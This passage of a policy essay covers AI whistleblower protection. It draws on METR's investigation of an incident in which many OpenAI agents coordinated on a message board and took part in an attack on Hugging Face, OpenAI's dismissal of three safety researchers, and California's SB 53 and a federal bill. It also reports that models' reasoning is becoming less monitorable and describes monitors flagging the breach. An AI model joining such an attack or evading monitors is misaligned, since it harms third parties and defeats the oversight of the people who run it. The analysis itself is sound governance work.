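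The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside investigators depend on the company's consent. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

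METR acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from letting anyone in next time. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. An employee who depends on a company for a salary has a similar problem, but an investigator can publish an unwelcome finding without risking dismissal by the company.

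Firmer rules could reduce this dependence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an organization that promotes outside audits, recently audited Google DeepMind without payment. It favors secure computing environments that let auditors examine sensitive material without the company sharing everything.

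In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against. The commitments are also voluntary, and a company could interpret them narrowly.

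### How auditors know where to look

An auditor with full access still has to decide what to examine. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and 1,200 of them take part in something dangerous, roughly as many as used the message board at OpenAI. An auditor who reviews the records of 100 randomly chosen agents has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 1,200. But METR found that only about 50 agents had joined the board in its first few hours. An auditor who took the same sample then would have about an 85% chance of missing all of them. An employee who had seen the messages could tell the auditor where to look.

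Reading even 100 records would be a lot of work, and METR received about 1,300. Each was so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They returned to OpenAI twice, partly because some of the data was missing and they had questions about how the company had put it together. They also mistook an agent's name, which appeared throughout the agents' messages, for a stage of a project, and learned what it was only on their third visit.

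An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' behavior in late May, one of the most important facts in the case, but the dates that OpenAI set also excluded this from the investigation, because the study period began a month later. The investigators could explain much of what the agents did, but their remit didn't cover OpenAI's own response or who at the company had known. The public learned about the internal team from OpenAI.

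Former employees can partly make up for this. Benton and Engels know what records an AI company keeps and which teams are likely to notice a problem, and they can use that experience at METR as long as they respect any confidentiality agreements they signed. But the industry changes fast enough that their knowledge will soon be out of date, and auditors will still need to hear from current employees.

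An auditor could ask to interview staff in private and choose whom to meet. Otherwise managers might choose, as they often do for government inspectors. In a private interview, an engineer who had seen the agents' messages in May could have answered a direct question about them without deciding whether they were serious enough to report. But the engineer would need to know that an honest answer was safe, since Catherine Coward, the nurse in Georgia, lost her job for giving one.

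## The dispute applied: OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On October 1 the company fired Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) sees a contradiction between the two events. OpenAI fired two other safety employees, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says all three mishandled sensitive information, but they say that they were doing their jobs and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

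### From a news article to three dismissals

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or software can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Safety researchers call a model monitorable if such checks work. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model, improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people.

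OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Its security team called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher then at Redwood Research. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt.

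The *Journal* first reported the dismissals on October 1 and later named the three researchers. A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company replied on X the next morning. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They requested answers by November 13, but no reply seems to have become public by early December.

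The two sides agree that Korbak's job included dealing with METR and that Wang opened a sensitive email in an executive's account. They disagree about whether the three researchers broke any rules and why OpenAI fired them.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI says "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to the researchers' contact with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of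 trust".

A company in OpenAI's position has good reason to be strict. Its model designs would be valuable to rivals, and authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer only weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. If each employee decided which technical details were harmless, one mistake could give away years of work. And if employees discuss that work with an outsider in disappearing messages, the company can't check what they revealed, even if everyone involved meant well.

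Some of the researchers' own evidence also supports the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of the firings. It also says that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the public statement by AI company staff. If OpenAI wanted to punish disagreement, it had plenty of earlier opportunities. But it might tolerate criticism and still object to employees who help outsiders check its claims.

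OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, which organization received it or which policies they broke, though its first statement mentioned "accessing and handling" information (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026)). It may have good reasons, since a detailed account could reveal the secrets it wants to protect or expose it to a lawsuit. But an independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence, and until someone does, the public has only OpenAI's word that its policies were clear.

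Defenders of employer discretion would argue, following Epstein, that OpenAI doesn't owe outsiders an explanation, and that its need to recruit will keep it from firing good researchers on a whim. This argument has some force because AI companies compete hard for such people. But applicants can't judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly unless they know what happened.

### The researchers' case

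Each of the three describes a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied monitorability and dealt with METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Tested models and worked with other companies on keeping AI monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Senior people supported the work, and he removed sensitive details |
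| Jasmine Wang | Managed safety programs | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason orally, not in writing, before a security guard walked him out. In the letter, the three point out that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies at the time. Korbak may therefore have broken a rule that was unclear or did not yet exist. Balesni was trying to persuade several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which he could hardly do without talking to people outside OpenAI. He says he discussed the work with board members and top executives and checked with his managers.

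Wang's account is the easiest to check. She says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox, indistinguishable from her own, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening one. OpenAI's records should show when she asked for her access to be removed and when she reported the mistake. If they support her account, this incident alone would be a weak reason to fire her, though OpenAI says it found several violations among the three researchers.

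They also deny leaking the story about Astra. They say the article undermined their effort to get companies to limit development of less monitorable designs, so they had no reason to leak it. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer the suspicion about Greenblatt, and the letter doesn't mention the Signal chats. According to Constantin, the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably mean that they shared nothing without permission, because METR's investigators worked from OpenAI's internal records. If so, the dispute is about what OpenAI had authorized.

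The three also argue that the dismissals will discourage others from speaking. If the company can suddenly punish conduct that was normal a month earlier, they write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An unclear rule may silence more people than a strict one, because an engineer who knows that every message to an evaluator needs approval can ask for it, while one who doesn't know what is allowed may avoid evaluators altogether. Investigators like METR's, who need staff to explain the data, would learn much less.

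The letter offers little evidence that employees have become quieter, and it does not come from a neutral source. But its prediction fits the evidence that workers complain less when they have more to lose. Its request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety groups would, if met, help careful employees whichever side is right about the dismissals.

Koch wrote the *Fortune* article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, and the three draw on experience working inside a frontier AI company and helping whistleblowers. They argue that if companies police themselves, each will share what suits it and hide the rest. They also think it was inconsistent for OpenAI to promise evaluators information and then fire people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. But a company can consistently open its records through an agreed channel and forbid its staff to use others. Their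 stronger point is that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. If a company is slow to disclose incidents, it matters more who else is free to talk about them.

### Disruption

OpenAI's complaint is about lost trust. It has not said that the three researchers delayed a release or stopped a team from working. Still, lost trust can disrupt a firm. If managers think safety researchers will pass model designs to others, they may stop showing them the designs, which would make it harder for the researchers to spot problems.

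That disruption counts against the three only if they could have avoided it. People can usually consult an outside expert without using disappearing messages. Many people turn these on by habit, so using them doesn't prove that anyone had something to hide. But a company could reasonably forbid them for discussions of its work, and employees could still give the same warnings.

Balesni's account is more troubling, because he says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him since he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that was the real objection, OpenAI was treating outside scrutiny as a disruption. A law meant to protect warnings would lose most of its purpose if it accepted that as a reason for dismissal.

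Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so by dismissing them OpenAI also lost two people who knew the incident well while the company was still dealing with the consequences.

The law on public employees would be a poor model for this case. If a legislature extended the *Garcetti* rule to private firms, Korbak's best argument, that talking to METR was his job, would defeat his claim.

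### Loyalty to the company or its mission

The three say that OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, was central to their lives and that they acted in line with it. According to ABC News, Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" as a corporation. A company that recruits people with a promise to benefit humanity can't easily call them disloyal for taking that promise seriously.

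Larmer's idea of loyalty to a firm's real interests is more useful at OpenAI than at most companies, because OpenAI has stated a purpose beyond profit. At an ordinary firm, an employee who defies managers for the sake of those interests has to guess what they are.

But the mission is too broad to settle which technical details an employee may send to whom. One sincere employee might conclude that humanity benefits if outside experts see a new model's design, while another might fear that a careless rival will copy it. An employee who promises confidentiality also owes it to the company whether or not they feel loyal to it. Balesni seems to accept this, since he says he removed sensitive details from the materials he shared.

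Much of what the researchers describe was responsible by Bok's standards. They worked with senior people inside the company, and after the firings they addressed their letter to its oversight bodies, though they also published it. The chats with Greenblatt are harder to assess. The researchers had little to apologize for if the messages contained general advice about monitoring, but OpenAI had a serious complaint if they contained unreleased designs, however good the researchers' motives were.

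### Where the sides disagreed about risk

OpenAI has not accused the three researchers of misjudging a danger, so on its account the case has little to do with the objection that protecting employees who raise warnings would replace the firm's estimate of a risk with one employee's. But the three did disagree with the company about how to respond to a danger that both sides recognized.

In the letter, the researchers say that AI companies should not make models harder to monitor while relying on monitoring for safety. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". According to Koch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Pachocki spoke of preventing a race toward models that nobody can monitor, even though the company's documentation described Astra as harder to monitor.

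As in Grace Pierce's dispute with Ortho, the two sides had much the same information and differed over whether to go ahead. But Pierce's whole team disagreed with her, whereas OpenAI's chief scientist publicly shared the researchers' main worry. It would be hard to dismiss that worry as one employee's odd opinion. But whether the worry justified delaying Astra depends partly on what other safeguards OpenAI had and how useful the model was.

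Two other OpenAI employees, whom the lawmakers don't name, disagreed even more directly with the company. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, they warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

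The attack made that warning look sound. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, because a known attack is easier to detect. Even so, the two employees had identified a real weakness that better monitoring might have fixed.

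Their case also shows the limits of protecting internal warnings. The executives heard the concern and decided that speed mattered more, which the law allowed. A ban on retaliation would not have changed that decision. It might have helped if the two employees had wanted to take the warning to an evaluator or a regulator, but the October dismissals may now discourage others from taking that step.

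### A dismissal with two explanations

OpenAI had already faced a dispute over motive in January 2026, when it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male coworker. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO, a North Dakota radio station that summarized the *Wall Street Journal*'s report.

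Either her opposition to the product or the accusation of discrimination could explain her dismissal. She may have discriminated against a colleague and also been an inconvenient critic, or managers may have used a weak complaint as an excuse to remove her. An investigator would need to know when the coworker complained, what the evidence was, and how OpenAI treated similar complaints against people who supported the product. Most of that information is private, partly to protect the coworker.

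The two sides disagree even more about earlier dismissals. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Wang alluded to such cases when she wrote that the three safety researchers "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

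A series of dismissals like this is some evidence of retaliation, but weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a company has 40 outspoken critics and fires 5% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons. On average, two critics will lose their jobs even if nobody retaliates. If managers also fire two people for their criticism, the total rises to four, and the public sees an official explanation for each, of which only two are true. But chance alone would produce four or more such dismissals in about one year in seven. The count is therefore not enough to establish which critics the company fired for speaking, or whether it fired any for that reason.

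A better test would compare how OpenAI treated employees who did the same thing. If others used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the official reason for the October dismissals would look much weaker, though the company could still say that what the three revealed was worse. Managers who enforced the rule only against people who annoyed them could have found a real violation and still acted from a bad motive.

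An arbitrator in a unionized workplace would ask to see the policy as it stood in September, the surviving messages, and the records of similar cases. None of this evidence is public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach of confidentiality, retaliated against people who were too open with evaluators, or did some of both.

### Whose judgment of AI risk

If one of the three had warned that a new model was too dangerous to release, it would have been hard to judge whether the warning was reasonable, because AI researchers disagree widely about severe risks. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About two-thirds thought good outcomes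 from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The survey is three years old, and many respondents may have changed their minds as AI improved. But it suggests that an estimate above 10%, like Evan Hubinger's, is not eccentric among AI researchers, though many would give a much lower one. A firm, or an employee who wanted to object, could therefore find qualified people to support almost any estimate.

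Safety teams may also attract people who are already worried. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI researchers think the technology is very dangerous. If 9% of them and 1% of the other 700 join safety teams, those teams will have 27 worried members and seven others. About 80% of safety staff will then be worried, compared with 30% of the whole field. Outsiders would learn less than it seems from a warning signed by most of the safety staff, since many of them held that view before they saw the company's models.

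The three researchers' careers fit this pattern. Korbak wrote a doctoral thesis on aligning language models, Wang led a team at the UK government's AI safety institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a group that studies misaligned AI. But that experience also makes them better judges of the evidence. People who worry about infections tend to become infection specialists, yet a hospital would not ignore a specialist's warning for that reason.

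Other employees have biases too. People who think AI is extremely dangerous may refuse to work on making it more powerful, which leaves more optimists on the teams that do. Many employees also own shares. Someone with $2 million in company stock would lose $100,000 if a delay cut its value by 5%, while most of the benefit of a safer product would go to strangers. Safety researchers who hold shares face the same loss, so their calls for delay go against their own financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticize OpenAI, probably believed what he said, though that doesn't necessarily make his warnings more accurate.

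A firm's judgment of a risk therefore depends on whom it hires and keeps. Suppose ten people advise a company on whether a model could cause a disaster. Five put the chance at 20% and five at 2%, for an average of 11%. If the company fires three of the advisers who said 20%, the average falls to about 7%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Directors who saw only the new average might conclude that the model had become safer.

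This problem is smaller for warnings based on tests. Researchers who say a model is becoming harder to monitor can plant examples of misbehavior and count how many the monitors catch. An optimist and a pessimist who run the same test should get similar counts, even if they disagree about whether the company should release the model.

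## How AI whistleblower laws and bills answer the objections

California's general whistleblower statute doesn't protect an engineer who warns a manager about a lawful but dangerous chatbot. In September 2025 the state passed a law that protects some employees of frontier AI companies when they give certain warnings about lawful hazards, and Congress is considering a broader bill. Both limit protection in ways that respond to employers' fears of disruption, disloyalty and one employee's mistaken view of a risk, but these limits also exclude some warnings the public would want to hear.

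### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) two weeks after xAI fired Devin Kim. The law applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or use a contract to prevent the report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

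The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law excludes dangers from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

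SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Courts may have to decide how broadly the definition applies.

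Covered employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the employee who made the report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. Such a rule might have made a difference at Enron, where complaints to executives never reached the board.

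An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. If the company worked out who had sent an honest but poorly supported report, it could punish the sender without breaking this part of the law.

SB 53 also requires the larger companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own safety promises may now be breaking state law. Any employee, whatever their job, can report that under the general whistleblower statute. Sophie Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes that the federal bill similarly protect reports that a company failed to follow its internal safety protocols.

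This approach largely avoids the problem of individual judgment, because a court can compare what the company did with what it promised, without estimating the danger. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Employees can use this approach to report violations of the framework, but not to report that the framework itself is too weak.

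### Why legislators narrowed it

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments in early September 2025 kept protection for employees but removed the other three groups, and restricted which dangers people could report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of contractors among changes meant "to address opposition concerns". It notes that auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, lost protection as a result.

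Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, said the change threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Her objection overstates the requirement, since the employee needs only reasonable cause. The Public Press also overstates the law's weakness when it claims in a table that the law gives no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk before anything has gone wrong.

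Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the limits to the Public Press. AI companies had asked legislators to consider the harm protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought that if too many people could claim protection, many more might use it unfairly. He also took seriously the companies' wish not to be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

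These concerns are reasonable, but they are a weak argument for excluding contractors. A contractor who writes to the attorney general exposes no more of a company's secrets than an employee who does the same. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Limiting who may receive a warning already provides most of the protection for secrets, so excluding contractors adds little and loses the knowledge of people hired specifically to find faults.

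The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any protection for warnings about lawful hazards. In a joint letter reproduced in the committee's analysis, they argued that existing law ties protection to illegal acts so that everyone knows where the line is. They wrote that researchers may disagree significantly about what is risky, and that a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" is inherently subjective.

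This is a fair description of the problem, but the solution they preferred would leave engineers unprotected if they warned of a danger to the public that broke no law. The letter suggests that other laws fill the gap, citing a California statute on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the California statute mainly concerns danger to workers, and the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley concerns fraud. Industry was also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53 and listed its "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's merits.

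### The federal bill

Congress's main proposal would protect many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. The Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It also applies outside companies that build AI, so it could protect a nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system as well as an engineer at OpenAI.

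These workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. They would need to reasonably believe they were reporting a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

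The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees and also appears in New York's general statute. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not read the phrase to require a catastrophe. It still excludes the vague fears that Sissela Bok thought did not justify going outside a firm.

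The words about an appropriate response are new to federal whistleblower law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue for removing them in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, written for two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). They fear that a worker would have to show both the danger and the company's failure to deal with it, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

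The reasonable-belief standard makes this less serious than they suggest, because a worker who reasonably thought the response inadequate should be protected even if a court later disagreed. A literal reading causes a different problem. When an employee first warns a manager, the company has had no chance to respond, so it may not have failed at anything, and the warning might not be protected. A court would probably try to avoid that result, since the bill expressly protects internal reports, but Congress could prevent the argument by applying the phrase only to reports made outside the company, where it makes more sense because it gives the firm a fair chance to fix the problem first.

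The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. When they wrote on August 20, Congress had enacted neither version.

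The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan proposal with its own whistleblower protections, was still a draft at that point. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three, though they give the draft partial credit for following good practice on issues such as reasonable belief and internal reports. None of the three seems to have become law by early December. They also compete with many other proposals, since members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

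Congress could also leave some employees worse off by passing a weak federal law that displaces California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. Separately, in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

### A serious but less than catastrophic danger

A hypothetical case shows how much the two texts differ. A company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and no law prevents its release. An engineer on the safety team finds that the model can help a criminal take over the pumps that give hospital patients their medicine, and thinks an attack could kill about 20 people. Managers read the results and decide to release the model while watching for misuse. The engineer tells a federal cybersecurity agency, and the company fires the engineer.

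SB 53 would probably not protect this engineer. A federal agency is an approved recipient and the job is probably covered, but the danger falls short in two ways. The first is the number of victims, although the law requires only a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, not a prediction of them. An engineer who could reasonably say that a much worse attack was a real possibility might meet this requirement.

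The second obstacle is harder to overcome. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here the criminal would be directing the attack. The attack would therefore not count even if it killed 200 patients, although it would if the model killed 200 by attacking the pumps on its own. The engineer's evidence about the pumps might be the same in both cases.

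The federal bill would give the engineer a good claim. The danger is substantial, and it is specific because the engineer can identify the equipment, the method and the likely victims. The company would argue that monitoring for misuse was an appropriate response. The engineer would only have to show that a reasonable person with the same evidence could think it inappropriate, not prove that it was. That would be fairly easy if the tests showed that the monitors missed most attempts, but if they caught nearly all of them, the company might win even though some danger remained.

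### What the limits leave out

Each limit in the two texts answers at least one objection to protecting critics, but at some cost in information.

| Limit | Where it applies | Objection it answers | Warnings it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only officials and people inside the company may receive the warning | Both | Disruption and disloyalty | Those given to an outside evaluator, a journalist or the likely victim |
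| Only staff responsible for serious risks may warn of lawful dangers | SB 53 | Disruption and individual judgment | Those from contractors, or from engineers on other teams who see a fault first |
| One incident must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property | SB 53 | Individual judgment | Smaller dangers, and large ones that hurt people one at a time |
| The company must have failed to respond appropriately | Federal bill | Disloyalty and individual judgment | Those about a danger that the company is handling adequately, or can claim to be |
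| The worker's belief must be reasonable | Both | Individual judgment | Honest suspicions without much evidence |

The limit on recipients matters most for the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. METR and Ryan Greenblatt are neither regulators nor part of OpenAI, so neither text would protect a safety disclosure to them as such. The texts also would not protect an OpenAI employee who had learned of the danger to Hugging Face in time and warned that company directly. Hugging Face could have changed its credentials within hours, while an agency would first have had to find out whom to contact.

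Keeping warnings confidential is easier to defend if the official who receives them can act on them, which is doubtful in California. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53's broader aim is to generate evidence for later policy. But the public will learn about employees' warnings mainly from a yearly report by the attorney general, starting in 2027, with the details anonymized and combined. The federal bill does better because it protects reports to members of Congress, who can hold hearings and change the law. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", a term that may not include members of Congress.

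The casualty threshold is also a poor answer to the worry about individual judgment. It keeps out minor complaints, but it requires an engineer to judge whether a fault could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people at once, which is harder than judging whether it is dangerous. Experts tend to disagree most about rare and extreme outcomes. The threshold therefore protects the warnings that are hardest to check, but not an engineer who can show exactly how a model would injure 20 people. The reasonable-belief standard addresses the worry more directly because a judge can ask what tests the engineer ran and what they showed.

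### Proof and penalties

SB 53 and the federal bill both make retaliation easier to prove than it usually is for an at-will employee. Under SB 53, the employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The federal bill borrows a similar rule from aviation law. These rules would matter in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the company and the employee explain a dismissal differently.

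Employers keep some protection against people who file a report to avoid losing their jobs. A California judge may order a company to stop retaliating while the employee's case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. But the order can't stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

The federal remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. A worker would complain to the Labor Department first and could take the case to a jury trial if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employers could not use contracts to send these claims to private arbitration.

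California's penalties look weak by comparison. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The employee can also sue for damages, which may be much larger. But the small fine is still a weakness, because statutes seem to have made workplaces safer only where employers faced strong penalties.

Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security. These penalties would get managers' attention, but they could also make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had ever raised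 a concern, the kind of disruption that defenders of employer discretion worry about.

Another proposal would treat any punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. California already has a similar rule. The proposal would help someone like Robert Gruendel, who says Figure fired him days after his warnings. It would also tempt employees who expected a bad review to file a report first, much as weak employees did in a laboratory experiment when any report brought protection. Requiring employees to reasonably believe what they report should discourage some of these reports.

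Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention shares explicitly, because courts disagree about whether lost shares count as back pay. They cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If back pay excluded equity, doubling it would yield 86% to 112% of the pay an engineer had lost, not counting any rise in the value of the forfeited shares. For workers on visas, dismissal can also end their right to stay in the country, so Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending.

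### Evaluators and the public

METR's staff would have no clear protection against retaliation by OpenAI under the federal bill, because they don't work for OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a company's non-public AI systems under a written agreement. This would restore some of the protection that was lost when California dropped contractors, and would also cover evaluators who work without pay.

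A ban on retaliating against outside evaluators might be hard to enforce. An AI company can retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back, and no federal law currently requires it to invite one at all. A judge could award damages if a company canceled an agreement the day after an evaluator wrote to a regulator. If the company instead let the agreement expire and chose a friendlier evaluator the next year, its motive would be much harder to prove.

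The most controversial proposal would protect some disclosures to the public. Workers could go to the press, for example, if they had reported the danger through other channels and seen no adequate action within a reasonable time. They could do so immediately if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for a similar protection in 2024.

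Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that the United States has not protected direct disclosures to the public in this way, though other countries have. They argue that such protection could reduce the need for burdensome regulation, since companies could innovate freely if their employees could alert the public to risks as they arose. The conditions also resemble the exceptions Bok allowed to internal reporting.

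Two of the conditions may be too generous. After the October dismissals, almost any OpenAI employee could cite the risk of retaliation for an internal report and go straight to a newspaper. An employee might also think a company had not taken "adequate action" even if it had studied the warning carefully and rejected it in good faith. The proposal would then protect employees who go public in the cases where reasonable people disagree most about the danger, and a published design or security flaw can't be made secret again.

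Congress could start with a narrower law that protects employees who give likely victims the facts they need to defend themselves. An engineer could then tell Hugging Face that its credentials were exposed, or a hospital that its pumps were vulnerable, without gaining the right to publish the model's design.
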